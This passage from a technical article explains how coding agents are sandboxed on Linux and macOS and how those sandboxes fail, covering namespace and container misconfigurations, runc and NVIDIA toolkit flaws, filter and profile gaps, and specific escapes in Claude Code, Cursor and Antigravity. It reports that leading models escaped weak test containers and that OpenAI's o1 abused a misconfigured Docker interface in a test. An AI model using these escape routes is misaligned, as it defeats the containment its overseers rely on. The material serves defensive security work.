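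The switch also disables bubblewrap in its usual form, so the agent loses its sandbox. An administrator can avoid this by installing bubblewrap as a setuid program owned by root, which builds the sandbox with root's real powers and needs no user namespace. But a bug in this privileged helper may then give an attacker root on the host. Debian's notes for bubblewrap 0.11.2 describe this setup as "deprecated and discouraged", and a newer version from Debian no longer mentions it as an exception. The helper also doesn't fix the sandboxes that browsers and other programs build for themselves.

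### Ubuntu's list of permitted programs

Ubuntu instead restricts user namespaces program by program. Canonical introduced this as an option in version 23.10 and turned it on by default in 24.04. An ordinary program on 24.04 can still create a user namespace, but AppArmor denies it all capabilities inside (Johansen, 2024, *Linux: Disabling network namespaces*). Programs known to need these capabilities have AppArmor profiles that lift the restriction.

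Programs without a suitable profile may fail. Most profiles identify a program by its path, so installing it in a different folder can break it. During the rollout described in Garcia's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, the server-management tool Cockpit lost a desktop component that used a user namespace to isolate its web server and browser. Firefox crashed when denied the capabilities, instead of falling back to a weaker sandbox. In 2025 Canonical turned the restriction off in Ubuntu 25.10's live session, which runs from an installation disk, because parts of the desktop could not start their sandboxes, according to Ubuntu's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd* (2025).

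Bubblewrap was a difficult case because it can start any program in a new user namespace. Canonical at first planned no profile for it, since a malicious program could have used bubblewrap to get around the restriction. Ubuntu later added one, but only for the copy at /usr/bin/bwrap. According to a note in OpenAI's source code, the sandbox failed on affected Ubuntu systems when Codex 0.115.0 began using its bundled copy.

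In 2025 the security firm Qualys reported three ways a local program could, under certain circumstances, bypass Ubuntu's restriction. Canonical replied that these were not vulnerabilities, because the restriction is an extra layer of hardening and a program that bypasses it gains no more access than most other distributions allow by default. This is a fair answer about Ubuntu's defaults, but a defender cannot rely on the restriction alone to stop a program from reaching a kernel flaw.

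Canonical has since enabled a second setting in Ubuntu 26.04, which stops an unconfined program from switching to a more permissive profile. A test table published by Openwall (2026) in July suggests that this matters, though the test involved only one exploit. The tester tried an exploit for an Open vSwitch flaw, probably OVSwrap, on dozens of systems. It worked in the default configurations of Debian 13, Fedora 44 and Ubuntu 24.04, despite the AppArmor restriction in Ubuntu 24.04. The default policy of Ubuntu 26.04 blocked it, as did Arch Linux's hardened kernel, which switches off unprivileged user namespaces.

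The stricter setting breaks more software. It disrupts most container managers that combine user namespaces with AppArmor, according to a contributor to *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a Linux Containers forum thread about package installation failing in containers. LXD, Canonical's container manager, resets the setting to 0 at startup, so an administrator has to check the running value as well as the configuration file to know whether the protection is active. The restriction also depends on AppArmor's code, where Qualys found the nine CrackArmor flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*.

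On Ubuntu, OpenAI suggests a command that turns off the restriction for the whole machine, the same change that made Ubuntu 26.04 exploitable in the July test. Anthropic also documents this command, whose effect lasts until the next restart, but offers a profile for /usr/bin/bwrap as an alternative. The profile is the better choice where it works, because the machine-wide command also lifts the restriction for the agent's hooks and local tool servers, which run outside the sandbox.

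### Forbidding new namespaces inside the sandbox

A coding agent may need user namespaces on the host to build its sandbox, but the tests it runs inside the sandbox rarely need to create their own. The policy can therefore let bubblewrap create user namespaces but prevent the programs it starts from doing so.

Bubblewrap's --disable-userns option prevents the confined process from creating more user namespaces. It sets the limit on user namespaces to one, enters that namespace, and leaves the process unable to raise the limit. A seccomp filter can also block the system calls that create namespaces. According to a developer's message archived by Openwall (2024), Flatpak began using both methods, although one may be redundant. The build system Zuul uses bubblewrap's option where the installed version supports it.

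The ban keeps kernel code out of reach and also stops the confined process from using new capabilities to rearrange its view of the filesystem. Removing capabilities when the sandbox starts may not be enough, because a user acting from the parent namespace has every capability in a child namespace they own. In a message quoted by Johansen, the security developer Solar Designer worried that an attacker could use a pair of nested namespaces to regain access to the packet filter. *Linux: Disabling network namespaces* (Solar Designer, 2024) had earlier proposed a kernel setting that would make capabilities ineffective below a chosen nesting depth. An outer container could then configure its network, but programs sandboxed inside it could not.

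Claude Code now blocks nested user namespaces by default. As a result, the Chromium browser exits with an error when a test starts it, and Podman, a container engine, cannot run without root. Anthropic documents three ways around this, each with a cost:

- **Start Chromium without its own sandbox.** Claude Code's sandbox stays intact, but the browser has less protection against hostile web pages.
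- **Exclude the command from Claude Code's sandbox.** The command then runs with the user's full access, and the agent may be able to edit a script that it runs.
- **Allow nested user namespaces.** Anthropic warns that code from a sandboxed command can then end up running on the host, and that users should not rely on any of the sandbox's restrictions against a malicious command. This setting alone is not enough for Podman.

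For tests that open only the project's own pages, the first option gives up the least protection. If the tests load pages from outside the project, a separate virtual machine is safer than any of the three options.

iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* argues that bubblewrap and similar tools may open a larger attack surface than they close. This can be true of a machine where an administrator enables user namespaces for every program just to run one sandbox. The argument is weaker where only bubblewrap may use them and the sandbox forbids new ones, because the confined process then cannot use the feature to reach more kernel code.

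### When the sandbox runs inside a container

Many teams run the agent in a container, where bubblewrap may lack the permissions it needs. Root inside a container often doesn't have CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so it cannot create mount or network namespaces directly. In March 2026 this made Codex's sandbox fail with an "Operation not permitted" error. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), Codex had called bubblewrap to create the other namespaces without a user namespace, and the fix was to create a user namespace first.

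That fix works only if the container allows user namespaces. A seccomp filter may block them, or the host may limit their number to zero. Talos Linux, a system for running container clusters, sets this limit to zero by default. In *'sandbox = true' requires Linux user namespaces, what gives?*, a post on the NixOS forum, the owner of a small Talos cluster describes raising the limit to 15,000 so that a build sandbox would work inside a container. The change applied to the whole cluster, and the owner recognised that it weakened the security of everything else running on it.

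A container can also allow user namespaces but prevent bubblewrap from mounting a fresh copy of /proc, the directory where programs read information about processes. Claude Code has a weaker mode that reuses the container's existing /proc, and OpenAI's Codex has an option to skip the fresh mount. Claude Code's weaker mode lets sandboxed commands see information about other processes in the container, so Anthropic advises using it only if the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

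If bubblewrap cannot start, the administrator has to either give the container more privileges, which may weaken its protection of the host, or run the tests without an inner sandbox. In the second case, the container can still protect the host, but the tests are no longer separated from the agent. They may then be able to read the agent's access key for its model provider or change the agent's configuration. A team can avoid both problems by running the tests in a second container that holds only the repository and has no access to the agent's files.

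## Mistakes in namespaces, mounts and container start-up

A sandbox can fail on a fully patched kernel if the program that builds it leaves out a restriction or adds an exception. Linux isolates each kind of resource separately, so a process given a new network namespace but no new process namespace stays in the host's process namespace, and Linux gives no error.

### What stays shared without each namespace

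Without its own mount namespace, the test run would use the host's file hierarchy, and bubblewrap could not hide the credential folders from it without also hiding them from the developer. Creating the namespace does not hide the folders by itself, because the new namespace can start with a copy of the old one's mount list, according to *mount_namespaces*, a Linux manual page copied by the university course CS50. Linux can also propagate later mount changes between namespaces, a feature kernel developers added so that a newly inserted disc would appear in all of them. As a result, an external drive that the developer connects mid-session can appear inside the sandbox. A correctly configured sandbox starts from an empty root, as bubblewrap does, and turns propagation off.

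A process can send signals only to processes in its own process namespace and in those nested inside it, according to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*. Without a separate process namespace, the test run could list every program on the machine and its command line, which sometimes contains a password. It could also stop the developer's editor, because both run under the same user ID. Reading another program's memory requires further permission. The kernel denies this permission across the boundary of bubblewrap's user namespace but may grant it in a container without a user namespace. The sandbox also needs a fresh /proc, because the host's copy still lists the host's processes.

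A network namespace has its own devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. If the test run shared the host's network namespace, it could bypass the proxy and contact any address on the internet. It could also reach services that listen only on the loopback device, such as a development database without a password. According to Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*, network namespaces also isolate abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file, so hiding folders doesn't block them. Unix sockets that do have a file remain reachable from an empty network namespace, so the builder has to keep them out of the file hierarchy.

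The namespace for inter-process communication (IPC) covers older forms of shared memory and message queues, which programs find without a file path. According to Linux man-pages' *ipc_namespaces(7)*, every process in the namespace can see the objects created there. Ordinary permissions still apply, but the test run has the developer's user ID and passes most of these checks. The bubblewrap arguments in the running example don't request an IPC namespace, so the test run shares the host's. If a database or display program on the host keeps data in such shared memory, the test run may be able to read it, even though the policy forbids reading the memory of host programs. One more argument to bubblewrap fixes this.

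A control group is a set of processes whose combined use of memory and processor time the kernel limits. Linux man-pages' *cgroup_namespaces(7)* describes how a process without a control-group namespace can loosen a limit on itself by changing the settings of the group above its own, if its user owns both groups. After creating the namespace, the builder also has to remount the control-group files from inside it, because an existing mount still shows the host's groups. Tests rarely need these files, so the simplest correct setting is to leave them out or make them read-only.

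Control groups can affect more than resource limits. In the older version, a group's settings can name a program for the host to run as root when the group becomes empty. A kernel flaw, CVE-2022-0492, let a process change that setting without the host administrator's privileges. A 2022 fix added the missing privilege check. Four years later, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw, as iThome's *容器逃逸* (2026) reported in June.

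### Settings that give host access back

A complete set of namespaces still protects little if other options reconnect the process to the host.

| Mistake | Assumption that fails | Correct setting |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | A container is a boundary whatever its options | Leave it off, and grant the single capability or device that the task needs |
| Surplus capabilities | Root inside a container has power only there | Drop all capabilities, add back individual ones, and use a user namespace that leaves out the host's root |
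| Writable host directory | The host treats the files in it as plain data | Mount one narrow folder, read-only where possible |
| Exposed device | File permissions protect the data on it | Give the process a minimal /dev of its own |
| Unmasked /proc | Everything in /proc concerns the container's own processes | Keep the sensitive entries masked or read-only |
| Inherited file handle | A process cannot use a file that is missing from its hierarchy | Close every unneeded handle before starting the tool |

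Running a container in Docker's privileged mode combines several of these mistakes. The mode grants every capability, exposes the host's devices, removes the masks from /proc and switches off the default seccomp filter and AppArmor profile. The container keeps its own namespaces, so it may still look isolated from inside. During a test attack, researchers at the security company Wiz started a privileged container and could then write to the host's whole filesystem, monitor its network traffic and debug its running processes.

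The harm an unneeded capability can do depends on the user namespace. Docker doesn't create one by default, so root in the container is user ID 0 on the host, and a capability such as CAP_SYS_MODULE lets a root process load code into the kernel that the container shares with the host. The kernel would refuse the same request from inside bubblewrap's user namespace.

A read-only mount prevents changes to files, but a process can still connect to a Unix socket on it. In Wiz's test, the attack first gave the container only read access to the host's disk, and the researchers then used Docker's control socket on that disk to gain full access to the host. The running example also mounts the whole disk read-only, so its policy has to hide the folders that hold such sockets or block Unix sockets with the seccomp filter.

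Device files can bypass the file hierarchy. The raw device for a disk exposes every file on it, including those in folders that the sandbox hides. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), Aleksa Sarai, who maintains the container-building program runc, mentions a developer tool that mounted the host's entire /dev into a container. The tool only needed to configure terminals, and a newer version requests only the terminal devices.

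Some entries in /proc describe the whole machine or control its kernel. One sets the program that the kernel runs, with full host privileges, when another program crashes. Container engines therefore mask sensitive entries by mounting something harmless over them or making them read-only. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), this mainly defends against root in containers without a user namespace.

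A file handle is the number through which a process uses a file it has already opened. The kernel does most permission checks when a process opens a file, and a program passes its open handles to the programs it starts unless it closes them or marks them to close when the new program starts. If an agent program opened a folder on the host and then started the tests without closing the handle, the tests could use that folder even though no path in their own directory tree leads to it.

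### The same container with one more mount

Suppose a team runs a repository's tests as root in a Docker container without a separate user namespace. The container has its own namespaces of other types, Docker's default capabilities, and a network that leads only to the proxy. The workspace is the only host folder it can reach. On a patched host, the tests have no direct way to affect anything beyond that folder and the sites the proxy allows.

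A colleague now wants to record the machine's load during the tests and adds one line to the configuration that mounts the host's /proc at a second location in the container. Docker's masks cover the container's own /proc but not this second mount. The tests can list the host's processes, and because root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, they can also change which program the kernel runs when a process crashes. That program would run on the host, outside the container's namespaces and filters, and give the tests control of the machine.

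Making the extra mount read-only would prevent changes to the crash handler, but the tests could still read information about the host's processes. A user namespace that excludes the host's root user would also prevent those changes. A better design runs the load monitor on the host and leaves the host's /proc out of the container.

### Why agent deployments invite these mistakes

When a sandbox is too strict, the work stops with an error, so teams tend to add permissions. They tend not to remove excess permissions, because these cause no errors and go unnoticed.

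In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) created 18 test containers with known weaknesses. Leading models reliably escaped those with privileged mode, writable host mounts or access to Docker's control service, which were among the easiest to escape. The paper links such settings to developer tools, improvised test harnesses and fast-moving agent prototypes.

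- **Containers inside containers.** An agent that builds or tests container images needs a container engine, and the quickest ways to provide one are privileged mode and access to the host's Docker service. A rootless image builder or a separate virtual machine avoids both.
- **Debugging.** A debugger may need an extra capability or a looser seccomp filter, and a profiler may need the host's process namespace. Someone adds the option to investigate one crash, saves it in the shared launch script, and every later session starts with it.
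- **Graphics cards.** A container that uses a graphics card needs its device files and libraries that match the host's driver. A tool with host privileges usually adds these as each container starts, so a bug in that tool can undo the container's isolation.
- **Credentials.** Mounting the developer's SSH or cloud folder lets the agent push code or deploy a service without further setup. A read-only mount offers no protection here, since a thief only needs to read the key. A short-lived token for one repository limits the loss.

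These mistakes can also occur outside the container's own settings. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker control interface on the test host, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

### Flaws in the program that builds the container

Even a correct configuration depends on the program that applies it. Docker and Kubernetes usually leave this to runc, which normally runs as root on the host. While runc starts a container, some of the container's limits are not yet in force, and runc has to handle files and paths from an image that may come from an attacker.

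CVE-2019-5736 let a malicious container overwrite the runc program on the host and so run its own code there as root. While runc was entering a container, processes inside could get a handle to runc's program file on the host. Oracle's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) attributes the flaw to this mishandling of file handles. The fix makes runc work from a copy of itself, so a container can no longer reach the original. According to Sarai's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), the attacker needed root inside the container, and someone had to either start a new container from the attacker's image or run a command in an existing container that the attacker had already been able to change.

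Many agent systems keep one container open and run each of the model's commands in it through Docker's exec function, as Marchand and colleagues do in their tests. A malicious package that changes the container during one command then has another chance to escape when the next command runs.

In CVE-2024-21626, runc versions 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 left a handle to a host directory open while setting the container's working directory. They closed it before the container's program started, but an image could already have specified a working directory that led through the handle. The program then started outside the container's file hierarchy and could reach the host's files. Version 1.1.12 checks that the working directory is inside the container and closes all unneeded handles. According to Sarai (2024), in *runc*, the only general workaround before updating was to run trusted images and avoid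 runc's exec function. Brockmeier (2024), in *Another runc container breakout*, noted that nobody had yet reported widespread attacks through container flaws of this kind.

The three flaws of November 2025 gave a container access to dangerous files in /proc. In CVE-2025-31133, runc tried to mask a file by mounting the container's null device, which is always empty, over it. If an attacker had replaced that device with a link to another /proc file, runc made the link's target writable instead. CVE-2025-52565 allowed a similar substitution when runc set up the container's console. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect data that runc wrote to /proc, including the label that determines which AppArmor or SELinux policy applies. After an earlier flaw, runc's developers had made it check that the target was a real /proc file, but not that it was the right one.

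All three flaws required a container with custom mounts, which an attacker can supply through an untrusted image or a Dockerfile, the file of instructions Docker uses to build an image. An agent that builds a stranger's repository may therefore be exposed before it runs any tests. The fixes took more than 20 patches and were released in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Two other container runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws.

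The table shows how far other defences helped on a host with an unpatched runc, according to Sarai's three advisories.

| Flaw | User namespace without the host's root | AppArmor or SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | Blocked it | Default AppArmor policy did not; SELinux depended on the package |
| CVE-2024-21626 | Reduced the damage | Reduced the damage |
| CVE-2025-31133 | Blocked writes to the dangerous files | AppArmor helped, SELinux did not |
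| CVE-2025-52565 | Blocked writes to the dangerous files | SELinux helped, AppArmor usually did not |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Running runc itself without root blocked most of the attack | Neither stopped the full attack |

An attacker could also combine CVE-2025-52881 with either of the other two flaws from 2025 to get past the security module, so the favourable entries in the last column apply only when each flaw is used alone. User namespaces have a better record than the security module. The maintainers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security flaws. A comparable mistake in bubblewrap, which runs under the developer's account, would not by itself give the test run root access on the host, but it could expose the developer's SSH keys.

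### A path that changes after the check

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds graphics-card support to containers. Wiz found that during start-up the toolkit looked up certain library paths inside the container, checked that they stayed within it, and then mounted them with host privileges. A crafted image could rearrange files between the check and the mount, so that an approved path led to the root of the host's disk. This flaw, CVE-2024-0132, affected version 1.16.1 and earlier in their default configuration, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024). Systems that used the Container Device Interface, a newer way of attaching devices, never ran the faulty code.

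NVIDIA's first patch for the flaw could be bypassed, and the bypass received its own number, CVE-2025-23359. Version 1.17.4 fixed both. The flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases it would have let an attacker take over a cluster shared by many customers. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) describes two more flaws in the programs the toolkit runs at start-up, one of which again involved following a link from a crafted image.

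The NVIDIA flaw and the runc flaws of 2025 share the same basic error, known as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A privileged program decides that a path is safe and then uses the path again, but an attacker can change what the path refers to in the meantime. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because some gap always remains between the last check and the use. The reliable remedy is to open the object once, check the open handle, and perform every later step through that handle, which keeps referring to the same object even if the path later points to something else.

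This remedy can introduce new flaws. After runc's 2019 flaw, Sarai worked on openat2, a Linux system call that lets a program restrict how the kernel follows an untrusted path. Brockmeier reports that adopting openat2 in runc caused one of the handle leaks behind the 2024 flaw. A builder that relies on handles therefore has to close each one before the container's program can use it.

The error can also break a virtual machine's isolation if a program on the host opens files for it. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines, shares the workspace through a file server on the host. On macOS, that server could reopen a deleted file from a stored path after code in the virtual machine had replaced a parent folder with a link. The code could then read or change any host file available to the account running the virtual machine, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026).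 Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.42.0. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported no known attacks as of September.

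## System-call filters and access profiles

Namespaces and mounts determine which files, processes and networks a tool process can reach. Filters and profiles then limit what the process can do with them. In the running example, the tests have to write to the workspace, but a careful policy keeps them from changing a few files there, such as Git's configuration, that programs on the host will later act on. Only some of the mechanisms in Linux and macOS can express this exception.

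### How a seccomp filter decides

Before the kernel carries out a system call, it runs the process's seccomp filter on a short record of that call. The record includes the call's number, its raw arguments, and the architecture, which here means the calling convention the program used. The filter can allow the call, make it fail with an error, kill the process, log the call, or leave the decision to a supervising program. Child processes inherit the filter. A process can add more filters, and the strictest result then applies.

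When a program opens a file, a system-call filter can see flags such as "for writing" but not the file's name. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction prevents a race in which another thread replaces the name in memory after the filter checks it but before the kernel uses it.

The documentation describes confusion over call numbers as the biggest pitfall in writing filters. A 64-bit Intel machine also accepts 32-bit calls, which have different numbers, so a rule that ignores the architecture may block the wrong call. A filter can also hand a call to a tracing program, and the kernel doesn't run the filter again if the tracer changes the call. Sandbox builders therefore have to forbid ptrace, the call that debuggers use, or allow it only with extreme care.

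To block an action, a filter also has to cover every system call that can perform it. The Linux kernel has more than 450 system calls, and developers regularly add more. AppArmor's *Where Do LSMs Fit?* names four that can open a file. The kernel documentation states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the amount of kernel code a process can reach, but other mechanisms have to control access to files and network destinations.

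### How AppArmor and SELinux decide

The kernel calls a security module at fixed points in its own code, for example when it opens a file or creates a socket. The check runs whichever system call the program used, and the kernel passes the module the file or socket itself. If several modules are active, all of them must allow the operation. Most systems run either AppArmor or SELinux and may add smaller modules such as Landlock.

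AppArmor controls access to a file by its path, and SELinux by its label. An AppArmor profile also lists the capabilities and kinds of network access that its program may use. A file keeps its SELinux label when someone moves it or gives it a second name, but SELinux requires one policy for the whole system with many thousands of rules, which few administrators can read.

The dispute over the two designs is twenty years old. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2006) objects that path rules can give a program different rights to the same file. A shell allowed only to read the hosts file at its usual path might be able to write to it through a hard link, a second name for the same file. A familiar path can also lead to a different file if a program has a different root folder. Supporters replied that path-based control was good enough for AppArmor's goals, according to *The AppArmor debate begins* (2006).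 The main Linux kernel has included AppArmor since 2010. The supporters' reply is more convincing for a print server, which has little reason to create files under new names, than for a coding agent, which can name files as it likes throughout its workspace.

Neither SELinux nor AppArmor checks every operation. In Linux 6.19, SELinux uses 217 of the kernel's checkpoints and AppArmor uses 80, according to the AppArmor project's comparison. The project warns against reading too much into these counts, because AppArmor can make finer distinctions at some of its checkpoints, but the difference means AppArmor checks fewer kinds of operation.

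A module also restricts only the processes that its policy confines. Red Hat Enterprise Linux leaves user sessions, including administrators', unconfined by default. If the developer in the running example uses such a machine, SELinux probably adds little to the sandbox, and bubblewrap's mounts and the seccomp filter impose nearly all the restrictions.

### How Landlock and Seatbelt decide

To restrict itself with Landlock, a program first lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as writing files or opening TCP connections. It then adds rules that allow those actions in particular folders or on particular ports, and asks the kernel to enforce the result. The kernel then blocks any listed action that no rule allows, for the program and for everything it starts. The program can add restrictions later but cannot remove any.

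The program can still take any kind of action it didn't list for restriction, and it can still use files it opened before the restrictions took effect. Salaün (2026) adds in *Landlock* that the module cannot yet control some actions, including changing a file's permissions or owner and reading its size and dates. Network rules apply to port numbers, not addresses, and cover only TCP and UDP, so they don't restrict other protocols such as SCTP.

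Landlock's controls depend on its version in the running kernel. Version 4 added controls for TCP, version 6 for abstract Unix sockets and signals, version 9 for Unix sockets that have a file, version 10 for UDP, and version 12 for namespaces and capabilities. Salaün recommends that programs check the version and enforce whatever the kernel supports. This gives users the best protection available on each machine, but the same release of an agent may block Unix sockets on a new laptop and, without an error message, leave them open on an older server.

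A rule in a Seatbelt profile can match an exact path, everything under a folder, or a text pattern, and a default applies to anything no rule covers. Lisichkin (2026) writes in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that a profile can only take rights away, and that agents still rely on the sandbox-exec command even though Apple deprecated it years ago. Seatbelt restricts the process but not the system services it may contact, so if a profile permits messages to a service, that service can act on the process's behalf outside the profile.

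The table shows how these mechanisms handle one request from the running example, in which the tests try to write to the repository's Git configuration file. The policy allows them to write elsewhere in the workspace. The last row shows a read-only mount for comparison.

| Mechanism | What the kernel compares | Can it protect this one file? |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Call number, flags and a memory address | No, because the request looks like any other write |
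| AppArmor | The file's path and the program's profile | Yes, with a rule that denies the path |
| SELinux | The labels of the process and the file | Only if the file has a label of its own |
| Landlock | The folders above the file and the permitted folders | Not if the whole workspace is writable |
| Seatbelt | The file's path and the process's profile | Yes, with a rule that denies the path |
| Read-only mount | The mount through which the process reaches the file | Yes, if the file exists when the sandbox starts |

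Landlock rules can only grant rights, and a grant on any directory above a file also covers that file. To exclude a single file, the program would have to grant rights to everything else in the workspace separately.

### Docker's two attempts to block Copy Fail

Exploiting Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that let a local user change cached file contents, required an AF_ALG socket. Docker tried to stop containers from creating one while some distributions were still preparing fixed kernels.

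Programs normally create a socket with the `socket` system call. Its first argument, the socket's family, is a plain number that a seccomp filter can read. Docker's default filter already blocked one family, AF_VSOCK, and version 29.4.2 began blocking AF_ALG as well.

Linux also has an older call, socketcall, which bundles creating, connecting and other socket operations into one. Its first argument identifies the operation, but the remaining arguments, including the socket family, are in memory that the filter cannot read. A filter could therefore block all socket creation through socketcall, but not the creation of AF_ALG sockets alone. Docker's engineers blocked socketcall completely. Linux 4.3 had added the newer direct calls for 32-bit Intel programs years earlier, so they expected the block to affect only a few old programs.

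Blocking the socketcall system call broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including SteamCMD, which installs game servers, and Wine, which runs Windows programs. Older versions of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, send all 32-bit socket operations through socketcall, as do all 32-bit Intel programs written in Go, including recent ones. Users could allow the call again with a custom filter, but an attacker in that container could then use it to reach AF_ALG. Limiting the block to 32-bit containers would have left AF_ALG reachable from 64-bit containers, because a process there can switch to the 32-bit calling convention.

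Docker version 29.4.3 allowed socketcall again and used the kernel's security modules to block AF_ALG sockets instead. Their checks run when the kernel creates a socket, at which point the socket's family is known regardless of which call was used. Docker's default AppArmor profile now denies AF_ALG, and a new SELinux policy module does the same for container processes. The seccomp rule for the direct socket call remains as an extra layer. Administrators could install these changes by restarting Docker's service, without restarting the machine.

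How much the rule helps depends on the host. Docker attaches its AppArmor profile automatically on Ubuntu and Debian. On Red Hat's systems, Docker doesn't use SELinux unless the administrator starts its service with a particular option, according to the AppArmor project. If neither module is active, a process can still reach AF_ALG through socketcall. Users of Docker 29.4.3 or later are therefore protected only where a security module enforces the rule. Docker acknowledges this in its announcement, although it first says that these users are not exposed. It also calls the kernel update the real fix.

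None of these changes affect the running example, because Docker's profiles apply only to Docker's containers. A developer who wanted to block AF_ALG under bubblewrap would have to disable the kernel module or rely on the agent's own seccomp filter, which has the same limitation.

### A profile that allows by default

Lisichkin, a researcher at the security company Pillar, examined the macOS sandbox in version 1.15.8 of Antigravity, Google's coding agent. The sandbox profile allowed every operation by default and then prohibited specific ones.

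Antigravity's profile let confined processes contact Launch Services, the macOS service that opens applications and documents. A program started by this service doesn't inherit the caller's sandbox. As a safeguard, macOS tags the files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services won't run a program with that tag. But some filesystems can't store tags, and the profile didn't forbid mounting one. A program placed on such a filesystem had no tag, so Launch Services ran it outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Apple had fixed an earlier bypass of this kind, CVE-2023-32364, in July 2023, but the fix didn't help under a profile that permits both mounting such a filesystem and creating application folders.

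The attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, turned on the terminal sandbox, and let the agent run commands without asking. Lisichkin points out that people set up an agent this way when they trust the sandbox to protect them.

Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), Google judged the flaw difficult to exploit because an attacker needs social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing hidden instructions. The unusual settings do reduce the number of people at risk. But Google's reason concerns how an attacker gets instructions to the agent, and a sandbox is meant to protect against an attacker who has already done so. Users of coding agents also routinely trust unfamiliar repositories. As of July 2026, Cohen and colleagues had recorded a fix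 for each of their findings in Cursor and Codex, but for the two in Antigravity they had recorded only Google's rating.

### Why vendors choose the weaker default

A profile's default applies to everything its writer forgot to list. Forgetting a permission in a deny-by-default profile breaks a program and someone complains, but a prohibition missing from an allow-by-default profile causes no trouble until an attacker finds it. Missing prohibitions also tend to accumulate, because new versions of an operating system add services and system calls that existing profiles don't list.

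Vendors accept this because denying by default breaks ordinary software. Lisichkin expects a developer to spend a week tracing unexplained hangs to some system service missing from the list. Claude Code's macOS profile, reproduced in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), denies by default and then allows messages to fifteen named system services and the reading of dozens of named system settings. According to comments in the profile, individual permissions are there for Python's multiprocessing library and for V8, a JavaScript engine. A coding agent runs whatever compilers, test frameworks and package managers its users have, and any of them may need another entry.

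A developer can write the list of allowed system calls faster by setting a seccomp filter to log calls instead of blocking them, running a trusted project's tests, and building the list from the log. The list will cover only the calls those tests made, so the next project may still fail. The project used for logging has to be trustworthy because any calls a hostile project made during the tests would be added to the list.

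Even a profile that denies by default usually allows by default in some areas. Claude Code's profile permits reading every file on the disk. It also permits writing to any file in the workspace except those with certain names, including Claude Code's settings, Git's user configuration, shell start-up files and the list of tool servers. Cursor, an AI code editor, protects a similar list of names in its workspaces. Docker's filter allowed every socket family that it didn't specifically block, so AF_ALG was open until someone added it to the blocked families. Landlock denies only the kinds of action that a program has named. Its designers chose this deliberately, because a kernel update that added new restrictions to existing sandboxes would break working programs. A reviewer should check these areas first, because a single missing entry there is enough for an escape.

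### A file that did not exist at start-up

In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, the project's .claude folder was writable, but the settings.local.json file in it was read-only. The sandbox failed to protect settings.json, in the same folder, if that file did not exist when the sandbox started. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), malicious code in the sandbox could then create the file and add a hook, which Claude Code would run with the user's full access the next time it started. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw.

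The mistake was to assume that every file worth protecting already exists. A read-only mount needs an existing target, and many repositories contain no such settings file. A path rule in a Seatbelt or AppArmor profile avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the file exists yet. The macOS profile that Plaskett reproduced contains such a rule for settings.json.

On Linux, the builder can make the whole folder read-only so that no new files can be created in it. If the tests must write to the folder, the builder can instead put an empty file at the missing path and mount that file read-only. The empty file may remain in the user's repository, which is untidy but harmless for most tools.

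### One object under several names

Git's configuration can name helper programs for Git to run, so Cursor's macOS profile denied writes to any path ending in .git/config. But a repository can keep its data in a folder with any name and use a small .git file to point to it. Cohen (2026) found in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that the profile's pattern did not match a configuration file in such a folder. The agent could therefore write a configuration file that named a helper of its choosing, and Cursor's own Git integration later ran that helper outside the sandbox.

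In Cohen's view, Cursor had protected "a filename instead of the thing the filename represented". Cohen proposes that the sandbox follow Git's pointer and protect whatever it leads to. This is hard to do in a profile written before the command starts, because the command may create the pointer afterwards. Cohen's other proposals avoid this problem. The Git integration could disable helper programs while it looks for repositories, and it could ask the user before trusting a new one. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

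A mount or path rule that hides a file does not hide copies of its contents elsewhere in the workspace. A user's report on Cursor's forum, *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, describes a Linux sandbox that hid a listed file at its normal path but still let the agent read any version committed to Git from Git's storage. A developer who has committed a password should therefore replace it.

Claude Code had the reverse problem, in which a familiar name led to unexpected contents. Git can attach extra working folders, called worktrees, to one repository. From version 2.1.38, Claude Code let a worktree be named .git, which Git normally reserves for the repository's own data, and it could also move to worktrees outside the sandbox. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), an attacker could combine this behavior with symbolic links and one of Git's helper programs to overwrite files in the user's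 home folder. One possible target was a shell start-up file, whose commands run outside Seatbelt when the user next opens a terminal. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker needed the user to clone a malicious repository containing hidden instructions and run Claude Code on it. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw.

### Why links must be resolved before the check

A symbolic link is a small file that contains a path. When a program opens the link, the kernel follows that path. The link can point anywhere, even to a path its creator has no permission to access, because creating the link only stores the path as text.

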